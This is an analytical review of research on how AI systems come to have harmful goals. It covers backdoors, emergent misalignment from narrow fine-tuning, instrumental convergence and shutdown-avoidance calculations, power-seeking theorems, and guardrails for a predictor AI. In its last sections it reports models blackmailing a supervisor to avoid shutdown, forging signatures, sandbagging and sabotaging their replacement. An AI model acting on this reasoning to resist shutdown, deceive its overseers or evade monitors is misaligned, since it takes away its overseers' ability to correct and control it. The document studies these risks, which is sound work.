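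A backdoor in a model's weights is hard to switch off without knowing its trigger. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's internal activity while it runs. A direction built from general questions about hidden behaviour worked no better than random ones. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger.

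Looking for hidden behaviour seems more promising than trying to suppress it without first identifying it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty, which doubled the rate at which a standard test uncovered behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in them. A defender could then remove or retrain the model, but only if they had known to ask about hidden behaviour.

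### Broad harm from a narrow lesson

Fine-tuning can give a model a broad harmful tendency that nobody deliberately trained into it. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also told people that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave criminal advice in reply to ordinary questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was 6%.

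In a control experiment, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code alone does not explain it. The effect also largely disappeared when the users in the data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Because the code was the same and only the assistant's apparent intent had changed, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote them.

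That control gives less clear results in smaller models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models fine-tuned on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those fine-tuned on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misalignment when the insecure code had no educational justification, but the finished models' answers showed no such difference. Betley and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in more capable models, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1, so a 14-billion-parameter model may not be capable enough to show the contrast.

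Training on other kinds of narrow data, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, has the same effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that 90% of the misaligned answers after the sports training had nothing to do with sport. Betley and colleagues even produced the effect by training on number sequences written by a copy of GPT-4o that they had told to be evil. In that case, the effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data, which suggests that a test in a different format could miss much of the problem.

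The headline percentages warrant some caution because another AI model usually scores the answers, often on fewer than ten questions, and a drop in competence can look like malice. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes models that had only overfit to the style of their fine-tuning data, which is less alarming than a change of character. For example, the judge marked the dark, story-like answers of a model trained on fiction as misaligned.

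Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate these possibilities. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. It leaves out items on the topic of the fine-tuning data and tracks whether the model has become less capable. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen harmful datasets, and for twelve of the datasets also trained a comparison model on good answers to the same prompts. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so leading questions alone do not explain the effect. But models with nearly the same overall score could behave very differently, so a developer cannot tell from that score whether a model has become deceptive or merely rude. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so small differences between models may be noise.

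Evidence that this misalignment is easy to reverse has also weakened. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice and then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They studied one model and mostly one dataset, but their result is a good reason to doubt reported cures that nobody has tested with answers of similar length.

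Remedies for misalignment caused by fine-tuning can also hide it instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but became misaligned again when a question resembled the original training data, so tests using only ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

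Emergent misalignment may not be a *goal*. Betley and colleagues describe it as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" harm. A model that recommends fraud in one answer and praises a dictator in the next is not pursuing any particular outcome. It acts more like someone with a nasty character than someone carrying out a plan. However, the same models also behaved more unethically in a test built around social decisions and were more willing to deceive. If a scaffold gave such a model tools and a long task, its character might well lead it to adopt goals of its own. The existing experiments mostly use single questions, so they provide little evidence about how persistently it would pursue those goals.

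### Why the harm spreads

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a persona the model already has. A villain who writes dangerous code would probably also give dangerous advice. A network that has learned to predict many kinds of people has picked up that such traits go together, so making one trait more likely makes the others more likely too.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked for such a character inside the network. They identified patterns of internal activity that grew stronger in misaligned models, including one they called a toxic persona. OpenAI, where the work was done, reports that strengthening this pattern made a model less aligned and weakening it made a model more aligned.

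Nadaf's experiment goes further because it identified the relevant patterns before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected only how the prompt described the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely along the same few directions, which he calls a persona subspace.

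He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activity throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. He also added the persona directions to a model that had no harmful training. Misalignment rose to 45.4% as he increased the amount added, while a random addition of the same size had no effect.

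This is strong evidence that the persona directions matter, but with them removed, the model also did not learn to give bad advice on the training subject. The intervention may have blocked the spread of the harm, or it may just have made the model unable to play any bad character. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment cannot establish whether the directions came from human text.

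A rival explanation is that general misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), found that a model can learn to misbehave on only one subject if training includes an extra penalty. Without the penalty, it learns general misbehaviour, which fits the training data better and is less easily disturbed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026), tried several training schedules, but none taught the narrow behaviour equally well with much less general harm. In most cases, the better a model learned the bad examples, the more misaligned it became elsewhere.

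These two explanations may be compatible. A model may learn general misbehaviour easily because its pre-training text links one kind of bad conduct with others. Soligo and colleagues found that the general version also influences how the model predicts ordinary pre-training text more than the narrow version does, as one would expect if pre-training had made it important.

A third possibility is that fine-tuning could make a model forget its safety training and revert to whatever tendencies it learned in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They fine-tuned models on real answers from an online chemistry forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. But forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training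 to forget. They warn against reading much into the exact rate, because the model answered every question with computer code and it was hard to distinguish insecure code from a hostile answer.

*Follow the Gradient (2026)* describes work that traced the features behind these personas to pre-training documents. Text formatted as instructions and responses, or phrased the way AI models write, seemed important for turning those features into misaligned behaviour. If that holds up, the misaligned persona may come as much from machine-written dialogue as from human villains.

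### Old routes or a new one

Someone could argue that fine-tuning adds nothing to the two-route argument because it uses the same algorithms as the rest of training, only later and on a smaller scale. It either imitates examples or rewards outputs, and developers have produced emergent misalignment with both methods.

The opposite reading is based on where the goal's content comes from. Whoever plants a backdoor chooses what it does, and could have chosen anything. The training examples don't need to resemble anything a human would write, as the lists of numbers show.

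For backdoors, the second reading is right. Clarke and colleagues tested a backdoor in a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits. They labelled some digits from 0 to 4 as 7 and put a white patch in the corner of each. After training on 500 of these, the network called other patched digits a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%, while unpatched digits almost never became a 7. The network had no reward and no personas, and the choice of 7 was arbitrary, so neither reward maximization nor human imitation could have determined what the backdoor does. Calling the labels "imitation" would make the word too broad to support the two-route argument.

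The network now favours the answer 7 for reasons unrelated to the evidence, which is how Bengio and colleagues describe a classifier that has acquired a preference. A bias towards 7 is harmless, but the same fault could be serious in a system that judges whether an action is safe.

Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. The bad examples are necessary, since matched good examples do not produce it, but it is unclear whether the broad harm would occur without anything learned from imitation. Nadaf came closest to testing this by removing the persona directions, but the test requires a model that still readily acts on what fine-tuning teaches, and his no longer did. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that fine-tuning teaches the narrow behavior and activates a character the model had already learned through imitation. Emergent misalignment would then belong mainly to the imitation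 route, with fine-tuning as a new trigger.

The difference matters for safety because a planted backdoor is deliberate sabotage, whereas a careful company can cause emergent misalignment by accident if it fine-tunes a model on data that contains mistakes or trains it to write flawed code for a security test.

### Retraining a goal-free predictor

Someone who obtained the weights of the Scientist AI's Predictor could fine-tune it to reintroduce both imitation and reward-seeking, starting from everything it had learned about the world. Fine-tuning on only 6,000 examples changed GPT-4o's character, so the retraining might take very little compute compared with the original training, although nobody has tried it on a system of this kind.

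Fine-tuning could also leave the model a predictor but make it give false answers on one subject. A chemical company might fine-tune a copy on false laboratory results for its own solvent, then offer that copy to regulators as a neutral judge of safety. If the false results entered the training data as factual observations, the Predictor's answer would be wrong in the way the company wanted, but the Predictor would still be honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because its answer would follow from the data it had.

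Poison from the open web would be less of a threat, because the Predictor treats a document only as a record of what someone wrote. One defence that Clarke and colleagues suggest against poisoned data is to remove marks that reveal where training examples came from, so that a model cannot use the source as a trigger. This would suit the Predictor badly, because it needs source information to learn how reliable each source is. Its developers would have to test whether changing only the named source ever changed an answer more than that source's track record could justify.

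Emergent misalignment might be less of a problem for a predictor that never learned to play characters. If the misalignment draws on characters a model has learned to play, the bad examples should have none to bring out in such a predictor. Fine-tuning it on false claims about medicine might make it wrong about medicine without changing its answers about banking. This prediction is attractive but untested.

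There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the Predictor must still model dishonest and malicious people to explain why they said what they did, and fine-tuning might teach it to answer as they would. Second, if Soligo and colleagues are right that general solutions are easier to learn, false medical claims might also teach the Predictor something like "dangerous things are safe", which would affect its answers on other subjects even without a persona. Researchers could investigate this with a small experiment that trains one network to imitate text and another to estimate what is true from converted records, fine-tunes both on the same false medical claims, and compares their errors on banking, law and engineering.

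### Protecting the weights from tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. The thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face suggest that open-weight developers have not yet stopped people from removing refusals.

Some methods work only if the person fine-tuning the model cooperates. Domingues and colleagues describe penalties and limits during training that reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could apply these to every job, but someone with their own copy of the weights could leave them out. Herbster and colleagues describe other methods that make a model's safe behaviour more robust, but a developer has to retrain the model before the threat arises.

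A more ambitious approach is to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines such knowledge to a known part of a network's weights during training, so that the developer can delete it afterwards. A thief would then have to train the model on the missing material, which is harder than extracting knowledge it already has. The method suits a chat model that has no need to understand pathogens, but is much less suitable for a guardrail, because a Predictor without knowledge of pathogens could not recognise a request that would help someone make one.

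Developers also need to check that what they tried to remove from a model is gone and not just hidden. Nadaf tried to remove the persona directions from the weights of a finished model. The edited model still became misaligned after the same small amount of fine-tuning as before, and about 97% of the persona pattern had formed again inside the space he had cleared. His edits targeted a bad tendency, not dangerous knowledge, but a developer who relied on deleting such knowledge would need to run a similar check before publishing the weights.

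For a goal-free predictor, keeping the weights secret still matters more than any known way of training them. An operator that controls the original can at least compare the files to confirm that the copy it runs is unaltered. A regulator who receives a predictor from someone else could ask it and the original the same questions and compare the answers, since both should estimate the same probabilities. But this would miss a backdoor unless one of the questions happened to contain the trigger.

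## The argument that harmless tasks yield harmful sub-goals

An AI system could do harm even if nobody has tampered with its weights and its user wants something innocent. Suppose a town asks an agent to transcribe its old parish registers. The agent can't do this if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running, even though the town didn't ask it to. Researchers call a goal instrumental if an agent pursues it because it helps to achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead to the same few instrumental goals, some of them dangerous.

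### The premises

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that harmless goals would not be enough to make AI systems harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources.

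The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard wording in 2012. Some things, he wrote, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Getting from the first half of that sentence to the second takes four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve it.
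2. Survival, resources and freedom from interference would help it achieve that goal.
3. The agent is capable enough to notice this and act on it.
4. Nothing else the agent values outweighs the benefit.

The second premise is hard to deny for most goals, although a goal of being switched off would be an exception. The third becomes more likely to hold as AI improves. The first is less certain, because a real system may not pursue anything as consistently as the argument assumes. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, which Omohundro acknowledges with the word "unless" and Bostrom leaves out of his sentence.

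Some harmful sub-goals are specific to a particular task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Convergent sub-goals get more attention because people can predict them without knowing the agent's goal.

### The shutdown calculation

Suppose the transcribing agent has a 0.9 chance of success if it keeps running, and there is a 0.2 chance that the staff will shut it down before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If it disables the switch first, its chance is 0.9. An agent that values success at 1 and failure at 0 will therefore disable the switch, unless it has a norm against doing so and assigns a penalty of more than 0.18 to breaking it.

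A norm that is strong enough for a small task may be too weak for a large one. Suppose the agent earned a point for every page and lost 500 points for touching the switch. On a 1,000-page job, disabling the switch would gain it 180 points, so it would leave the switch alone. On a 10,000-page job, the gain would be 1,800 points, so it would disable the switch. An absolute rule would avoid this problem, but someone would have to define what the rule forbids. An agent forbidden to touch the switch could still copy itself to another computer.

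Whether the agent should try to disable the switch also depends on how well it can evade the staff. Suppose they catch an attempt with probability d and always shut the agent down when they do. An agent that tries then has a 0.9 × (1 − d) chance of success, which exceeds 0.72 only if d is below 0.2, the risk of shutdown it already faces. A clumsy agent might therefore leave the switch alone, but try to disable it once it became more competent.

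The calculation also assumes that shutdown is random, but the staff would probably have a reason for it. Suppose the agent wants its transcriptions to be accurate, and the staff step in mostly when it is making mistakes. If it would have only a 10% chance of success in those cases, disabling the switch adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, to its overall chance of success, and a weak norm is enough to outweigh that. This holds only if the agent cares about accuracy and believes the staff can judge it.

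### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a more general result that doesn't assume a particular goal. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, that an agent moves between.

In a simple example, an agent can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or take a corridor to three rooms, where it must pick one and stay forever. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that cares about the long run wants to end up in the final state with the highest reward, and each of the four is equally likely to have it. Shutdown is therefore optimal in 25% of cases and avoiding it in 75%. With 99 rooms, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99% of cases.

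The result does not depend on the rewards being random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, to the four final states, and only 6 of them give the highest reward to shutdown. Turner and colleagues count in roughly this way when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second.

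They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it for a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. In the example, the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number.

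The theorem covers only optimal agents, which always choose the best action in an environment they know perfectly. It assumes that rewards depend only on the agent's current state, and it doesn't establish which rewards training would lead a real system to pursue. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They left learned behaviour to future work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the theorem and takes up learned behaviour in a later chapter.

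### Useful, pursued, catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe conflates three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Even fewer people would want to rule the world than would want to rob a bank.

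That is a good objection to Bostrom's wording, which goes directly from usefulness to pursuit. It is weaker against Omohundro's version, because values like those that stop Thorstad in the bank example are how a person's drives would be "explicitly counteracted". The remaining disagreement is whether AI systems will have such values, and whether those values will be strong enough.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He accepts that training will leave some misalignment, but notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values its other goals so highly that they outweigh this concern. He thinks Russell's cancer example assumes a machine with a primitive understanding of instructions. When he gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked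 whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

However, a question that spells out the atrocity is an easy test. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests less often when told to use tools than when answering in text. Thorstad also says that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests they open would be a mistake. That may be true, but the model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up a key it had no use for. Moral understanding makes the cancer scenario much less likely, but we can't infer from it what a model will do in the middle of a long task, when the harmful step looks like a technical detail.

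### Random goals and trained goals

Thorstad's best objection to the theorem is that real agents do not get their values by shuffling numbers among outcomes. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, and values the outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18, or 75%, make a crime the best option, the same share as in the shutdown example. Yet nobody would conclude that only luck keeps him from being a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would raise the percentage without making him any more likely to commit one.

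A defender of the theorem could reply that training shapes only the values it covers. If a developer never trained a system on situations involving shutdown, the system's attitude to shutdown might be close to arbitrary, and counting rearrangements would be a reasonable first guess. Suppose training instils the right attitude in 90% of systems and leaves the other 10% no better than random. The theorem's 75% would then apply only to that 10%, so 7.5% of all systems would avoid shutdown. That is far fewer than "most", but it would still be a serious problem in systems that run hospitals or power grids.

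Another of Thorstad's objections poses a bigger problem for the theorem. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In Dreamland, the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland offered 12 final states and the corridor still led to three rooms, Dreamland would be optimal in 12 cases out of 15, or 80%. So either there is an easy fix for shutdown avoidance, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in one place is much the same as counting them in another. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

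The shutdown calculation starts from a particular goal, so Dreamland doesn't affect it. An agent that wants to transcribe registers gains nothing from Dreamland's thousand rooms full of sheep. The calculation is therefore better evidence for instrumental convergence than the theorem, though it is far simpler.

Thorstad also objects that power in the theorem's sense is compatible with benevolence. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also try to put itself in a good position to do so. He cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering humans could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Bengio and colleagues suggest a reason to doubt that this would protect people for long. An AI that relied on human labour would have a motive to cooperate, but if it sought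 to preserve itself, it might cooperate only until it could manage without us.

### Tasks that end

The incentive for self-preservation also depends on how long the task lasts, since the agent has no further reason to stay on once the task is finished. If the risk of shutdown is 1% a day, disabling the switch adds only 0.009 to the probability of finishing a one-day job. Over a 100-day job, the risk of at least one shutdown is about 63%, and disabling the switch adds about 0.57. A norm against disabling the switch, if worth 0.18, would easily outweigh the gain in the one-day job but fall far short in the 100-day job.

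The wording of the task can also weaken the incentive to disable the switch. If the town asks for at least a 70% chance of success, the honest plan meets the target with a 72% chance. The plan that disables the switch meets it too, so the agent still needs a reason to prefer the honest plan, but a very small one is enough. If the town instead asks for the highest possible chance of success, the honest plan falls short whenever another plan has a better chance. The agent could also keep rechecking the pages after the job is finished.

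These points narrow the argument to agents with long or open-ended goals, a real chance of getting away with interference, and norms that are weak or full of loopholes. Thorstad claims that the leading arguments for expecting catastrophic power-seeking fail, not that power-seeking is impossible. Companies want agents that can work alone for long periods, so developers are trying to create conditions under which the argument applies.

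### A goal and a planner

Bengio and colleagues discuss instrumental goals mainly under reward maximization. They argue that nearly any goal involves sub-goals, and that an agent may choose one without realizing, or without caring, that its users would disapprove. They add that an AI can learn the same sub-goals directly by imitating people, who also want to survive and gain power.

But the shutdown calculation needs only a goal and a planner. Suppose a programmer writes a planner for the parish registers by hand. The program lists possible actions, including disabling the switch, and the probability that each will lead to a finished transcription. The probability is 0.72 if the switch is left on and 0.90 if it is disabled, so the program disables it. Nobody trained this program with rewards or on human text, so the route counts as separate under the removal test. The content of the harmful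 sub-goal came from the assigned task and the facts about the switch.

This route is unusual because it needs an existing goal, from a prompt, a line of code, a reward or a persona, which it turns into another goal. Closing the other routes would not close this one, because people will keep giving agents harmless tasks. In that respect it overlaps with careless requests from users, but Mei's spa booking request itself called for the harmful outcome, whereas the town never asks for anything to happen to the switch.

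One could reply that Bengio and colleagues located the problem correctly, because good planners come from reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable description of how companies build agents. Reward can also teach a sub-goal directly, as when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests and it came to value keys for their own sake. A model might therefore disable a switch because it has worked out that this helps it complete its task, because similar moves earned reward in training, or because it is playing a character who wants to live.

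These explanations predict different behaviour when the circumstances change. If the staff tell the agent that they will shut it down only after it has finished the last page, an agent that had calculated its sub-goal would leave the switch alone, since disabling it would not help the agent finish. An agent acting from a trained habit, or playing a character that wishes to survive, might still disable it. Anyone who reports that a model resisted shutdown needs a comparison like this before attributing the behaviour to instrumental reasoning.

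### Asking a predictor for a plan

An objector could argue that even a goal-free predictor, which has no task, could develop harmful sub-goals, because accuracy is itself a goal and the system could make its predictions more accurate by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training never rewards this, which is a good answer if training follows their rules.

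Asking for a plan can still lead to harm, even if the Predictor answers accurately and has no preference about the switch or the registers. Suppose the town asks how likely the transcription is to succeed under each of two plans, and the accurate answers are 0.72 for the plan that leaves the switch alone and 0.90 for the plan that disables it. A scaffold that picks the plan most likely to succeed will then disable the switch. Bengio and colleagues warn about asking for whole plans because of this danger.

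The way a question is posed can greatly change how often the harmful plan is chosen. Suppose there are 100 candidate plans, of which 99 leave the switch alone and succeed with probability 0.72, and one disables it and succeeds with probability 0.90. Asking for the plan most likely to succeed always selects the harmful one. The alternative is to ask which plan the agent probably used, given that it succeeded. If all 100 plans were equally likely beforehand, the harmful plan has a probability of 0.90 / (99 × 0.72 + 0.90), or about 1.2%, so a scaffold that drew a plan at random according to these probabilities would rarely disable the switch.

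That protection disappears when the task is very hard. Suppose the town wants all its registers transcribed by tomorrow. Each of the 99 honest plans has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the last plan, which takes over the local hospital's computers, has a 50% chance. If the agent succeeds, the probability that it used the hospital's computers is about 99.98%. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of case, in which a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules and the search for a plan finds a loophole in them.

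The problem could also arise when the Scientist AI helps with research, one of the three main uses Bengio and colleagues propose for it. They want it to suggest the experiments that would most reduce scientific uncertainty. But the most informative experiment on a new vaccine might be to infect people deliberately, and a system that sought information above all could also tamper with the source of its measurements. Bengio and colleagues would therefore put a guardrail on proposed experiments and exclude such tampering from the options the system considers.

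### Short horizons

One remedy that Bengio and colleagues mention is to limit how far ahead a system can plan. The corridor example gives a rough measure of how much this helps. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal comes to

0.5 + 0.25γ.

An agent that cares about the distant future (γ close to 1) avoids shutdown about 75% of the time. An agent that looks only at its next step (γ = 0) just compares the corridor with the shutdown state, so it avoids shutdown 50% of the time. A short horizon removes the bias towards staying on without creating one towards shutdown.

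A short horizon also doesn't prevent harmful steps that help with the task quickly, such as taking over the hospital's computers for one night. Many useful jobs are also long. A scaffold could split the registers into one-day jobs and start a fresh planner each morning with a note about what remains. No single planner would have a reason to protect the next one, unless the note included an instruction to make sure that tomorrow's work could go ahead. Then keeping the system running would be part of today's task, and the short horizon would no longer help.

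### Questions about consequences

Another remedy is to ask the Predictor about each plan's effects before anyone adopts one, such as whether the staff would still be able to stop the agent. The Predictor would give a high probability for the honest plan and a low one for the other, exposing the harmful step. This is probably the greatest advantage of a predictor over an agent that makes its own plans, because a predictor that meets its specification has no incentive to hide the step. But the remedy depends on someone thinking of the right question, and people who would ask about an off switch might not think to ask about the hospital.

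To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system about an imagined world in which its answer has no effect. This is a weak defence against harmful steps in a plan. If the town asks which plan would work best if someone carried it out, disabling the switch is still the right answer, even if the reply itself changes nothing. The danger comes when people use the plan in the real world.

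### Rejecting a plan under any plausible reading

The last remedy is a stricter guardrail. Safety rules are ambiguous, so Bengio and colleagues would have the system consider several interpretations of each rule and reject an action that is too likely to violate any plausible one. Suppose the rule is that the agent must not interfere with the staff's ability to stop it. The Predictor assigns 60% probability to the reading that the agent must leave the switch alone, and 30% to the reading that it must also do nothing that makes the switch harder to use. The remaining 10% goes to the reading that the agent must also report anything that might make the staff want to use the switch.

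Now the agent proposes to work only at night, when the building is empty. That breaks the rule under the second and third readings, which together have a 40% probability. A guardrail that blocks only plans that probably break the rule would allow this one. The stricter guardrail would block it, and would also block a plan to leave errors out of the daily report, which breaks the rule only under the third reading.

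But it also blocks many harmless plans. If each reading ruled out 5% of harmless plans, independently of the others, ten readings would block about 40% of them and twenty would block about 64%. Blocking a plan can also be risky if the agent is halfway through it, such as when it is moving the only copy of the registers to a new server. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent would need a cautious default action for such moments.

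They also suggest refusing questions with a very improbable premise, which would help with the overnight deadline. Without assuming success, a randomly chosen plan has only about a 0.5% chance of meeting that deadline, so a guardrail that refused premises with a probability below 1% would block the question. But it might also block a question about how researchers could cure a disease that no one has yet cured.

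The more serious difficulty is that a planner's search can find harmful plans that the guardrail misses. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, the scaffold submits 5,000 harmful plans among many others, and the errors are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one gets through. If harmful plans tend to have the best chance of success, the scaffold will probably choose one that got through. This can happen without any part of the system wanting to evade the guardrail. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand this kind of pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that a guardrail on plans needs a very good definition of harm, although their safety argument for the Predictor doesn't need a perfect one.

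The town could reduce the pressure by having the scaffold compare fewer plans. If one possible plan in 10,000 is harmful, a scaffold that compares 20 plans has about a 0.2% chance of finding a harmful one, while a scaffold that compares 100,000 is almost certain to. But the smaller search would probably produce a slower or less reliable transcription, and a rival contractor who compared more plans could offer the town a better one.

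## Evidence of harmful sub-goals in AI agents

The agent that transcribes parish registers is imaginary, but since 2024 researchers have put real models in similar situations. In 2026, agents also did harm that nobody had scripted, some of it to real companies and people. These cases leave little doubt that models sometimes take harmful steps nobody asked for. It is less clear why they do. In the most informative experiments, researchers change one condition at a time to see what makes the harmful step disappear.

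### A strong goal, a plain goal and no goal

Scheming means covertly pursuing an aim that a model's developers or users would reject. Scheming is "in-context" when the model gets its goal, or its reason for secrecy, from the text it is processing. In December 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a set of tests for in-context scheming. In one test, the model learns that a successor with a different aim is about to replace it, and has a chance to copy its own weights over the successor's.

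Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes three versions of the instructions. The strong version gives the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and tells the model it must succeed in the long term and that nothing else matters. The plain version gives only the goal. The last version, which Apollo used in a single test, gives no goal. In that test, several of the 2024 models deliberately answered badly to avoid a procedure that would make them unlearn what they knew.

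More capable models schemed more on average with both strong and plain goals, although the results varied widely between tasks. In a scenario about a farming company, an early version of Claude Opus 4 forged a legal commitment with fake signatures to stop the company from changing its animal welfare strategy. Apollo found that the version Anthropic released schemed roughly half as often as the early version when given a plain goal or no goal, but its rate with a strong goal was not significantly different.

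The strong version is a poor test of what a model would choose to do. The argument for harmful sub-goals assumes that nothing else the agent values outweighs the benefit, and telling the model that nothing else matters comes close to making that true. Apollo originally wanted to test whether models were *able* to see that scheming would help them, and now thinks the results reflect both ability and inclination. It considers the version without a goal its only clean measure of inclinations learned in training. That version is good evidence that some unwanted aims do not come from the prompt, but weak evidence about sub-goals, because the model had no assigned goal for its bad answers to serve.

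### The threat of replacement

Lynch and colleagues (2025) carried out the blackmail experiments that Kutasov and colleagues later tried to explain, and called the behaviour agentic misalignment. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Claude 4 read fictional company emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the work as a study of conflicting goals, in which the agent often defended its original goal against the company and its own replacement.

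An agent in that position has both a goal and its own existence to protect, so the blackmail alone does not show which one motivated it. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers who had varied the conditions found that such behaviour came largely from prompts stressing the goal's importance (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without that language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell almost to zero, and businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

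*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a later post from Google DeepMind, isolates the effect of the threat. An automated auditor acted out 17 scenarios, and Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the runs, or up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them. In one scenario, the model had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. A second AI agent rebuilt this scenario in a fixed form and removed one element at a time. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Deleting phrases that described the model as a powerful agent in a sandbox reduced sabotage further.

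Nearly all the sabotage in that scenario therefore depended on the threat. But the assigned task cannot explain the sabotage, because resisting replacement does not improve a budget summary. Either the model valued its own survival to some degree, or it was playing the role of an AI that does. The DeepMind researchers found a good deal of such role-play. When Gemini models recognize a scenario as fiction, they tend to play along, even in the role of a misaligned AI. The other main cause the researchers identified was excessive goal-seeking, in which a model overlooks limits its user took for granted. This is closer to a harmful sub-goal than role-play is, and it appears to get stronger as models become more capable.

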